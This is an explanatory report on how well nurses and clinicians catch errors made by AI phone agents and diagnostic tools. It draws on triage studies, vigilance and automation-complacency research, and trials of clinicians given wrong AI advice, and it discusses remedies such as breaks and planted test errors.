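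ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. (The study's abstract gives 48% and 35% for the two ends of the scale. These must be the shares the tool got right, not its failure rates, because they equal 100% minus the errors.) A system with the same miss rate would overlook 26 of the 50 emergencies in the 10,000-call example. The real figure on a phone line could be much better or worse, because the researchers wrote their cases to stress the tool and the 960 responses covered only 60 cases.

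The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but underrated other emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the early stages of respiratory failure, for which it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy said in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that it struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious", and a few flickers of light in the evening are a danger of that kind.

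epocrates' *ChatGPT under‑triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advice shifted towards less urgent care when symptoms were played down, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If ChatGPT would otherwise have given the less urgent advice 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplying those odds by 11.7 gives about 1.3 to 1, or 57%. Patients often play down symptoms in much the same way, with remarks such as "I think I'm just tired".

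In some cases the tool had identified the danger. In one described by Digital Health Insights (2026), a patient had signs of early respiratory failure, and ChatGPT Health explained the risk in its written analysis but then advised waiting. This somewhat supports Hippocratic AI's design, since a separate checker that read the analysis could have flagged the advice. A checker would help less on a call where the model has half a second to answer and writes no analysis.

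A reviewer for the journal called the design and analysis of Ramaswamy's study rigorous, but thought the tendency towards the middle of the scale probably came from the training data. If so, other models that learned from similar data could have the same tendency, and adding a second model as a judge would help less than its error rate alone suggests.

Tests of how AI responds to suicide risk have given mixed results. In Ramaswamy's study, the tool showed messages about crisis help in some cases involving suicidal thoughts but not others, with no consistent pattern. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) put 30 questions about suicide, rated for risk by 13 clinical experts, to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, but their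 responses did not reliably distinguish between intermediate risk levels. The study did not test whether a chatbot could recognise a suicidal person who never mentions suicide, like the patient who wants "it to be over".

There is also evidence against relying on the agent's own doubt to trigger escalation. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot et al., 2025) tested twelve models on multiple-choice medical questions, some of which had no correct option. The models mostly failed to recognise this and confidently picked a wrong answer. Those models are now old, and current ones may be better at admitting doubt. A clinic can check its own agent by having test callers give ambiguous answers and counting how often the agent asks again or fetches a nurse. If it rarely does either, a rule that escalates calls when the agent is unsure will protect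 very few patients.

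## Do people notice errors in a system that is usually right?

If an agent can't be relied on to ask for help, a clinic could have a nurse listen from the start. But by the time the woman mentions her flashes, the nurse may have heard eighty calls that week without a problem. Psychologists have studied people in this position since the 1940s, when they were concerned about radar operators.

### Mackworth's clock

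The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate why people on long watches missed signals. He built a clock-like dial with a pointer that moved round in equal steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants watched it for up to two hours and reported the double steps. Mackworth reported in 1948 that detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and more slowly after that.

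Other laboratories found the same pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three of them, each with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two it started at around 70% and ended just above 50%, after 80 minutes in one laboratory and two hours in the other. The decline can also start much sooner. In a 2019 experiment that compared people with jumping spiders, the people went from about 80% to 70% in roughly twelve minutes. (The spiders went from 57% to 40%.)

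Performance doesn't always decline during a long watch, though. On a simulated air traffic display, men who watched 4 or 8 targets for two hours got no slower at spotting the critical ones, while men who watched 16 got slower. A nurse monitoring only one quiet call might therefore stay alert better than the participants in Mackworth's clock test.

### Three ways to miss more

An operator who misses more problems late in her shift may have become worse at telling a real problem from a harmless remark. She may instead be telling them apart as well as ever but want more evidence before she interrupts. Or she may have stopped listening for a while. Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to separate the first two, which requires counting false alarms as well as misses. If H is the share of problems she reports and F the share of harmless calls she reports:

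d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well she tells the two kinds of call apart. The second, c, is her criterion, or how much evidence she wants before acting. (Vigilance researchers usually call d′ "sensitivity", but it is a different quantity from the sensitivity of an alert, which is simply H.)

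These invented figures show how each change would look:

| The operator | Problems reported (H) | Harmless calls reported (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of her shift | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Wants more evidence | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Tells them apart less well | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Isn't listening on 40% of calls | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

When the operator in the bottom row listens, she is exactly as good as she was at the start, but her average figures make it look as if her judgement has got worse and she has become more cautious.

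Researchers have argued over these explanations for sixty years. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people on watch became more reluctant to report a signal, but their d′ did not fall. In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that d′ did fall. Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that d′ falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a memory of what is normal. But in 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 test conditions from 42 studies and found that d′ fell in many more kinds of task than he had proposed, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.73.

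Some of that loss may not be real. Thomson and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that people in these experiments often raise almost no false alarms from the start, so F can hardly fall. If they then become more reluctant to report a signal, only H drops, and d′ seems to fall when it hasn't. McCarley and Yamani (2021) avoided this problem by varying the strength of the signals, and found evidence of lower d′, more reluctance and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a large earlier data set in 2022, they found more lapses rather than a loss of d′. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that a measured loss of d′ can be an artefact, but that this doesn't justify rejecting all such losses. Of the three changes, the growing reluctance is the best established.

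The distinction matters to a clinic because each cause has a different remedy. A nurse who hears the problem but doubts that it justifies interrupting needs permission to interrupt more freely. A nurse whose mind has wandered needs a break. One who is listening but can no longer hear the problem may need clearer audio or fewer hours.

There is less agreement on why this happens. Some theories hold that watching uses up mental resources. Others attribute it to boredom. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that attentional capacity shrinks when there is little to do, so an underworked operator has less attention available when something happens. Other explanations include mind-wandering and the brain's tendency to respond less to a repeated stimulus. *The vigilance decrement* suggests that several of these causes usually operate together. If so, a single remedy may not be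 enough.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The explanation that fits call supervision best is that people learn how often to expect a signal. In 1978 Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that observers first overestimate how common signals are, then report fewer and fewer until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. On this account, a nurse who hears one uneventful call after another and raises her standard for interrupting is adapting sensibly to what she hears, but she also becomes more likely to miss a call in which the patient needs her to interrupt.

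In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun tested how the rarity of a target affects whether people report it. They showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. These targets made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. When targets were rare, people reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. Over time people became more reluctant to report, especially when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other rows (d′) stayed the same. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar pattern in a mock baggage search (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

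Errors on patient calls are probably much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. If the agent mishandles a problem in one call out of 100, and each call lasts ten minutes, a nurse who listens continuously will hear one such problem about every 17 hours. The three laboratories whose curves appear in the review gave their observers one target every two minutes. The laboratory percentages may not carry over to such a low rate, but the trend suggests that the nurse would do worse than those observers.

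### Watching a machine that catches most of the faults

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had no machine helping them, a nurse listens to software that handles nearly everything itself, and she usually has other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experiment on this situation in 1993. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 US Navy report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

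In the experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four temperature and pressure meters for faults. The computer did most of the meter-watching. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a meter's pointer off centre. When the computer caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

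For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 of 16 (87.5%) for some and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

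The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but their results then diverged. After four blocks, the group whose computer had changing reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant-reliability group then caught more faults than before but still fewer than the other group, even though both had done well when they practised the task by hand.

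People whose computer caught 87.5% of faults did no worse at noticing its failures than those whose computer caught 56.25%. Their performance depended on whether the computer's reliability stayed the same. However, May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though never as many as when they did the job by hand.

In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was watching the meters detected faults very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Those who missed faults did so because they were also flying and managing fuel, not because the faults were hard to see. This should encourage anyone who wants nurses to listen to calls.

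Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this and later studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and reached a similar conclusion. They found that automation complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals, so a second nurse on the line may not fix the problem.

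On this evidence, a nurse who only listens to one call is fairly likely to notice errors. If she also has to read the transcript of another call, type guidance and finish her notes, her situation is more like that of the people in the simulator. A clinic would also want an agent that behaves the same way every day, but detection was worst when the system's reliability was constant.

A more accurate agent can still be safer, even if its operator is less attentive. Suppose one agent mishandles 1% of calls and its half-attentive operator catches 30% of those errors. That leaves seven uncorrected errors per 1,000 calls. If another agent mishandles 5% of calls, which keeps its operator alert enough to catch 80% of the errors, ten remain. But a clinic that buys the better agent shouldn't expect its operator to be as alert as the second one.

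### When a miss isn't complacency

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers used the word "complacency". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling an operator complacent because she missed a signal blames her for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A person with several jobs cannot look at everything all the time. To show that she was complacent, researchers must show that she checked less often than an ideal monitor with the same jobs would have.

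In the flight simulator, a fault that the computer missed stayed visible for ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the meters every ten seconds would catch them all. That takes 60 glances per block. If the computer caught 87.5% of faults, the person would find two missed faults per block, or one for every 30 glances. If it caught 56.25%, the person would find seven, or one for about every nine glances.

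Each glance at the meters does some harm, because it leaves the joystick and the fuel unattended for a moment. If missing a fault does as much harm as 20 glances, the ideal monitor with the 87.5% computer would never look at the meters and would miss every fault. If a miss does as much harm as 50 glances, the ideal monitor would look every ten seconds with either computer. The same poor detection rate can therefore be rational or negligent, depending on how harmful a miss is compared with a glance, which the experimenters never specified.

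*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a fuller calculation of this kind for a multi-task flight simulation. In that model, too, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the computer was. The researchers applied the model to earlier data and concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance of people with constant, highly reliable automation. These people monitored less efficiently than others, which seems to suggest complacency, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as people come to trust the machine.

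Several of the findings hold despite the objection. In the 1992 report, the two groups faced the same number of faults on average and had the same other tasks. If the people whose system had constant reliability missed faults because they were using their attention efficiently, they should have flown better or managed their fuel better than the other group, but they did neither. The result for people who had only the meters to watch also holds, because it doesn't depend on any theory of ideal checking. In experiments with decision aids, researchers have also recorded which information people opened before they accepted a recommendation. Some didn't open enough to verify it, while others looked at information that contradicted the machine and followed it anyway, which counting glances would not have detected.

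The claim that operators gradually become lazy is much weaker. This matters for the nurse who left the cataract call too early, because a clinic might record "complacency" as the cause and send her for training. If an ideal monitor with her workload would also have missed the remark, the workload needs to change.

### Remedies

Telling people to pay attention is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work. Mackworth found that urging his participants to be especially alert had no effect. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The EU's requirement that makers help overseers "remain aware" of the bias may therefore achieve little.

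Practice with real failures is more promising than general training. People who met a few wrong recommendations while training to run a simulated process plant later checked the system's advice more thoroughly. Call operators could similarly listen to recordings in which an agent accepted a vague answer or skipped a question, and then be asked what went wrong. This would take a few hours and some preparation. Even if operators check more afterwards, they may still miss the next failure, particularly if it is of a kind they haven't heard before.

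#### Taking turns with the machine

Another approach is to give the work back to the person from time to time. The first experiment in the 1992 report tested how such switching affects performance. Eighteen people did the three simulator tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one of the tasks automated for ten minutes, then took it back, four times over. A comparison group of six had no automation. Automating one task helped people with some of the others, although the benefit faded with practice. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people took a task back.

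The same experiment gives a rough idea of how closely people supervise a task they have handed over. The researchers designed the software to make small mistakes, such as letting the target drift or switching off a pump late. Participants later reported noticing 50% of these mistakes on the joystick task, 40% on the meters and 25% on the fuel. The researchers deliberately did not encourage participants to look for mistakes, so an operator whose job is to find them should do better.

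In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether taking turns with the automation helps people detect its failures. In the same kind of simulator, people noticed few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Some of them then took over watching the meters for ten minutes. When the automation came back, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had not taken over.

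This is the best reason for nurses to keep making some follow-up calls themselves. Bainbridge wanted hands-on work to preserve operators' skills, and the 1996 result suggests that it may also restore their attention. If a nurse makes calls for ten minutes in every hour, the clinic loses only a sixth of her listening time, and the patients she phones still get their calls.

#### Shorter watches

Breaks have the longest record of success. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or a telephone call in the middle of the watch reduced or removed the decline. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins asked people to watch a clock-like dial while also responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded more slowly as the watch went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

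Jenkins's schedule takes up about a tenth of the operator's time, which a clinic could manage. Alternating half-hours of listening and other work costs more because each listening post needs two nurses. Between listening periods, a nurse could ring patients who are waiting for a callback, which would give her both the break and the manual practice.

The gap between two calls may not count as a break. If another cataract call begins ten seconds after the last one ends, the nurse is still doing the same job, and she may spend those ten seconds reading about the next patient. Jenkins's interruptions worked because people stopped watching. (Amphetamines also improved Mackworth's results in the short term, but no clinic should try to repeat them.)

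#### Planted errors

Airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. The software then shows the screener that the picture was a test and whether they caught it. A clinic that tests its supervision with calls from actors before launch could continue those calls afterwards, and could add some in which the agent makes a deliberate mistake.

The planted errors make targets more common, which in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment made people report more of them. They also give the operator feedback on her performance, which Mackworth found could reduce or remove the decline in detection. Real errors provide almost no feedback, because a nurse who misses the woman's flashes may never learn what happened to her.

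More frequent targets also bring more false alarms. Take an operator with a d′ of 2 who hears 1,000 real calls, ten of which contain a problem. If planted errors lower her criterion from 1 to 0.5, these would be the results:

| | Problems caught, out of 10 | Harmless calls interrupted, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Without planted errors (c = 1) | 5 | 23 |
| With planted errors (c = 0.5) | 7 | 66 |

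The clinic helps two more patients but interrupts 43 more harmless calls. That looks worthwhile if the nurse just asks one extra question and leaves. It is less so if she takes over and spends ten minutes on each call, because nobody may then be free to help other patients.

Planted errors must also resemble real ones. If every actor clearly says "I'm seeing flashing lights", nurses will learn to recognize the actors. The script should include a patient who blames the flashes on tiredness and a call in which the agent never asks about flashes. The clinic also needs to end each test promptly so that the operator doesn't send an ambulance.

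### From dials to conversations

Most of this research used pictures, pointers and lights. A phone call is different in ways that could help the operator or hurt her.

Listening does not seem to protect people from the decline. Mackworth found it in listening tasks as well as visual ones. In Parasuraman's 1979 work, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual. At both rates and in both tasks, the share of signals they reported fell over time, and so did their false alarms. Their sensitivity (d′) fell only when the sounds came at the faster rate and they had to compare each one with a remembered loudness.

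A listening nurse also relies on memory. She has to remember the question while the patient answers, and she judges "a little in the evenings" against the many plain "no"s she has heard that week. But the resemblance calls for caution. When See and colleagues looked at tasks with symbols such as digits, the combination of speed and memory no longer had its strong effect. That finding may apply here because words are more like digits than tones, although a conversation isn't much like either.

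In 2016, Thomson and colleagues tested people on a task that depended more on meaning. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the researchers mixed in names of other creatures, which were easy to confuse with the targets. Over time people became more reluctant to respond, but when the researchers compared only the targets with these similar words, people were still as able to tell them apart. If the same holds for calls, a tired nurse might still be able to tell a patient's report of flashes in the eye from a mention of camera flashes at a wedding, but need to be surer before she unmutes herself.

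A conversation is more varied than a moving clock hand, and a patient's voice may hold a nurse's interest better. An operator whose attention drifts can also look back at the transcript, if it is accurate. But a fluent agent makes an error sound like part of a normal conversation. The people in the simulator could see a pointer move off centre, whereas a call sounds no different when the agent accepts "I'm just tired" and goes on to the next question in the same friendly tone.

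Omissions are even harder to notice. In nearly all vigilance experiments, the observer has to detect something that appears, moves or makes a noise. When an agent fails to ask about flashes, there is no such event to detect. The nurse can catch the mistake only by keeping track of every question the agent should ask, and she may not realise one is missing until the agent says goodbye.

Software could make some omissions visible to the operator. Her screen could list the five cataract questions and mark each one as answered "yes", answered "no", unclear or not yet asked. Near the end of the call, a line still marked "not yet asked" is much easier to notice than the absence of a question. The marks could repeat the agent's own misunderstandings, so the screen should show the patient's words beside each one.

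No one has measured how well nurses would notice an AI agent's errors on live calls. *The vigilance decrement* covers research up to 2025 but describes no experiment in which people monitored phone calls, and its studies of listening used tones and noise. In the simulator studies, people supervised meters, pumps and a joystick rather than an AI agent that talks. These studies give good reason to expect missed errors, but a clinic could not use them to estimate the recognition rate, whether 80% or any other figure, that it would need for its own calculations.

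A vendor or hospital could run the missing experiment on recorded agent calls, without putting patients at risk. It could edit errors into about one in a hundred calls and have nurses listen for whole shifts while doing their usual other work. Half the errors should be wrong statements by the agent, and half should be questions it never asked. The researchers could then compare how many errors nurses catch in the first and last half-hour of a shift, and whether nurses who take breaks catch more than those who don't. At ten minutes a call, testing 100 planted errors would take about 1,700 hours of listening, or roughly one nurse's working year. That would be expensive for a small clinic but not for a company that handles millions of calls.

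## Do clinicians correct wrong AI advice?

A nurse who listens live has to notice a mistake as it happens, whereas a clinician who reviews an AI's report after the call has its recommendation, time to judge it and usually the evidence behind it. If the woman who blamed her flashes on tiredness gets a "Pass", the reviewer can scroll down to read what she said. An operator who reads an AI-written briefing before joining a call is partly in the same position. To find out how often clinicians correct a machine when reviewing its work, researchers have deliberately given them wrong advice.

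### Planted errors

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. For each mammogram it suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

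| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases. But nobody in the experiment read cases without advice, so part of each gap may come from right advice helping rather than wrong advice hurting.

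*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the score covers all six cases and the errors did harm only where they occurred, the loss on the three faulty cases was about 28 points.

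All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% in each group consulted it. A reviewer whose job requires opening the AI's report can't ignore it in the same way.

The most worrying error for a call reviewer is a "Pass" that should have been a "Fail". *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, examined a similar error, cancers that an AI missed. The study tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first worked unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect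 AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Their rate of eye fixations also fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 a second.

The same readers became better at dismissing the AI's false alarms. On the 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. A mark gives the reader a specific spot to check, which an unmarked image does not. If this carries over to calls, a nurse will be fairly good at rejecting a needless "Fail" and much worse at catching a false "Pass".

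#### How much of this is the AI's fault?

A clinician can agree with wrong AI advice because it misled her, or because the case is hard and she would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured both. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI that listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other consultations, the researchers ran the AI in the background, where the doctors couldn't see it.

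When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounted for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and a difference of that size could be chance in a study this small. Overall, the AI helped doctors include the right diagnosis in their lists of up to three, which they did 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it. However, doctors working without the AI had no other reference sources, and one author works for the company that makes the AI.

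Other studies report less extreme results than Dratsch's. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. In another study, cited in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, clinicians abandoned a correct decision to follow a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. In a 2012 review of older research, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in the studies they could pool.

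These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Clinicians correct a good deal of wrong advice, but no experiment supports counting on a clinic's reviewers to catch nearly all of it.

### When advice helps more than it harms

Planted-error studies are designed to make advice wrong often. Dratsch's rate was 30% and the Pakistani trial's was 50%. To know whether advice does good overall, one also needs to know how much the right advice helps. If *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong:

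accuracy with AI = (1 − e) × accuracy with right advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice

As an invented example, suppose a nurse judges 80% of reports correctly alone, 88% with correct AI advice and 45% with wrong advice. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, her accuracy drops to about 75%. If it is wrong 5% of the time, her accuracy rises to about 86%. She breaks even when the AI is wrong about 19% of the time, so an AI can be worth having even if its errors badly mislead people. But the patients in the 5% are worse off than they would have been without the AI, and they may be the ones with unusual symptoms.

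In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, a 2026 study of ear images, clinicians made 1,300 assessments, each time giving a diagnosis, seeing the AI's and then giving a final one. They corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones, though the AI had disagreed with their first answer in only 13 of those 46. When the AI did disagree, they accepted its answer 79% of the time, and their final diagnosis was then right in 96% of cases. When they rejected its answer, they were right in only 32%, so with an AI this accurate, deferring too little caused more errors than deferring too much.

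In breast imaging, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested 12 radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Their AUC, a measure of how well they ranked cancers above healthy cases, was higher with AI. Jeff Hall (2025), in Diagnostic Imaging, reported a 4% gain and no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. The radiologists also looked at the areas with cancer for longer with AI.

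Better evidence comes from real screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. The final results, published in January 2026, included cancers found between screenings, which radiologists have often missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so screening with AI was at least no worse.

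MASAI tested radiologists and AI working together. It shows that a well-run service can rely on AI and still work well, but not how often a radiologist overruled the AI. A radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group, which protected patients when the AI was wrong. A call service in which nurses see only the reports marked "Fail" lacks that protection for the reports they don't see.

#### Which of the two is better alone?

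Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by how much individual results vary:

g = (average of the combination − average of the comparison) ÷ pooled standard deviation

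The human-AI combinations outperformed people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. On average, then, using the stronger of the two alone would have produced better results, at least on the outcomes the experiments measured.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. In one set of experiments they describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points below the AI alone.

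*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found the second pattern in medicine. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the second group.

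The meta-analysis doesn't support dropping the reviewer from calls once a clinic's AI is good enough. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. A nurse who reviews a call can also replay the audio or phone the patient, and so get information the AI didn't have. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations gained 0.22 on average, but with so few experiments, that could easily be chance.

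### Physicians who reviewed an AI's interviews

The closest experiment to a clinician reviewing AI calls comes from Google. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of the company's research system for medical conversations. It interviews the patient but must not give any diagnosis or recommendation specific to that person. A second AI agent checks every reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times.

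After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician then opens the case in a "clinician cockpit" that shows the full transcript beside the note. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This review doesn't have to happen while the patient waits, so it can be done hours later.

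The researchers ran 60 scenarios with actors who typed their answers. Each actor played the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of the three was allowed to give advice. The reviewing physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, didn't know which of the three had done the interview. Other physicians then graded everything against the scenario's correct answer.

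g-AMIE did better than both human groups on most measures. It kept to the ban in 90% of interviews, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (92%) and more often than the physicians (72%). After review, its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases by an automated grading, compared with 63.3% and 53.3% for the two human groups. The human interviewers had to work in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates them.

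#### What the reviewers changed and missed

The physicians approved a message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of g-AMIE's 60 cases. Across the study, they rated the changes to about 40% of the note's sections as probably clinically relevant. They cut wordy passages from g-AMIE's notes, including its reasons for the diagnosis. In all three groups' work, they removed invented details and added instructions to send the patient for more urgent care.

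Yet the edits rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. Graders rated the diagnosis better after editing in 4 cases, worse in 13, and equally good in 43. Edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved the diagnosis in 12 of 60 cases. This matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which a human's changes help a weaker partner and harm a stronger one. Some of the harm may be less serious than it sounds, since a physician who deletes a few alternative diagnoses to shorten a note could lower its grade without endangering anyone.

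In most cases, the graders also thought the physicians had not edited the notes appropriately, and they rated the decision favourably in only half of g-AMIE's cases.

Physicians could not fix some gaps by editing. Each scenario had ten "red flag" symptoms that an interviewer should cover, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% for the human groups. A missing question is easy to overlook in a transcript too, and the physicians could get the answer only by asking for a follow-up, which they did in 4 of the 60 cases. Even with ample time and a perfect transcript, a reviewer may still approve the report if the agent never asks the cataract patient about flashes.

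Careful review saved physicians time, but it still took around 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Skimming a briefing in a few seconds while a patient waits is a very different task, so g-AMIE's results are of little use in predicting how well an operator would do it. Most of the study's authors work for Google, and the patients and their illnesses were simulated.

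### Can better design make people check?

In a study of six breast radiologists in Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, judging a case before seeing the AI's answer did little to stop readers from following wrong advice. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category without telling the readers. When the readers saw the AI's rating first, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they had to give their own rating first, they still changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9%.

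When a nurse judges a call before seeing the AI's advice, there is a record of her first judgment. If she marks a call "urgent" and changes it to "routine" after seeing the AI's "Pass", the clinic can find that call and ask why. The software could also require a second opinion for every change from "urgent" to "routine". But *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists who judged first, found that some kept their rating and only became more confident in it, mostly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A nurse who did the same would leave no record of the AI's influence, and might be slower to phone the patient back.

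*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) lists prompts that ask people to double-check among several remedies that had little success. Designs that force people to think may work better. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people either decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or click to request it. People then followed wrong advice less often than when they simply got an explanation, but they liked these designs least. The participants were laypeople choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so nurses might react differently.

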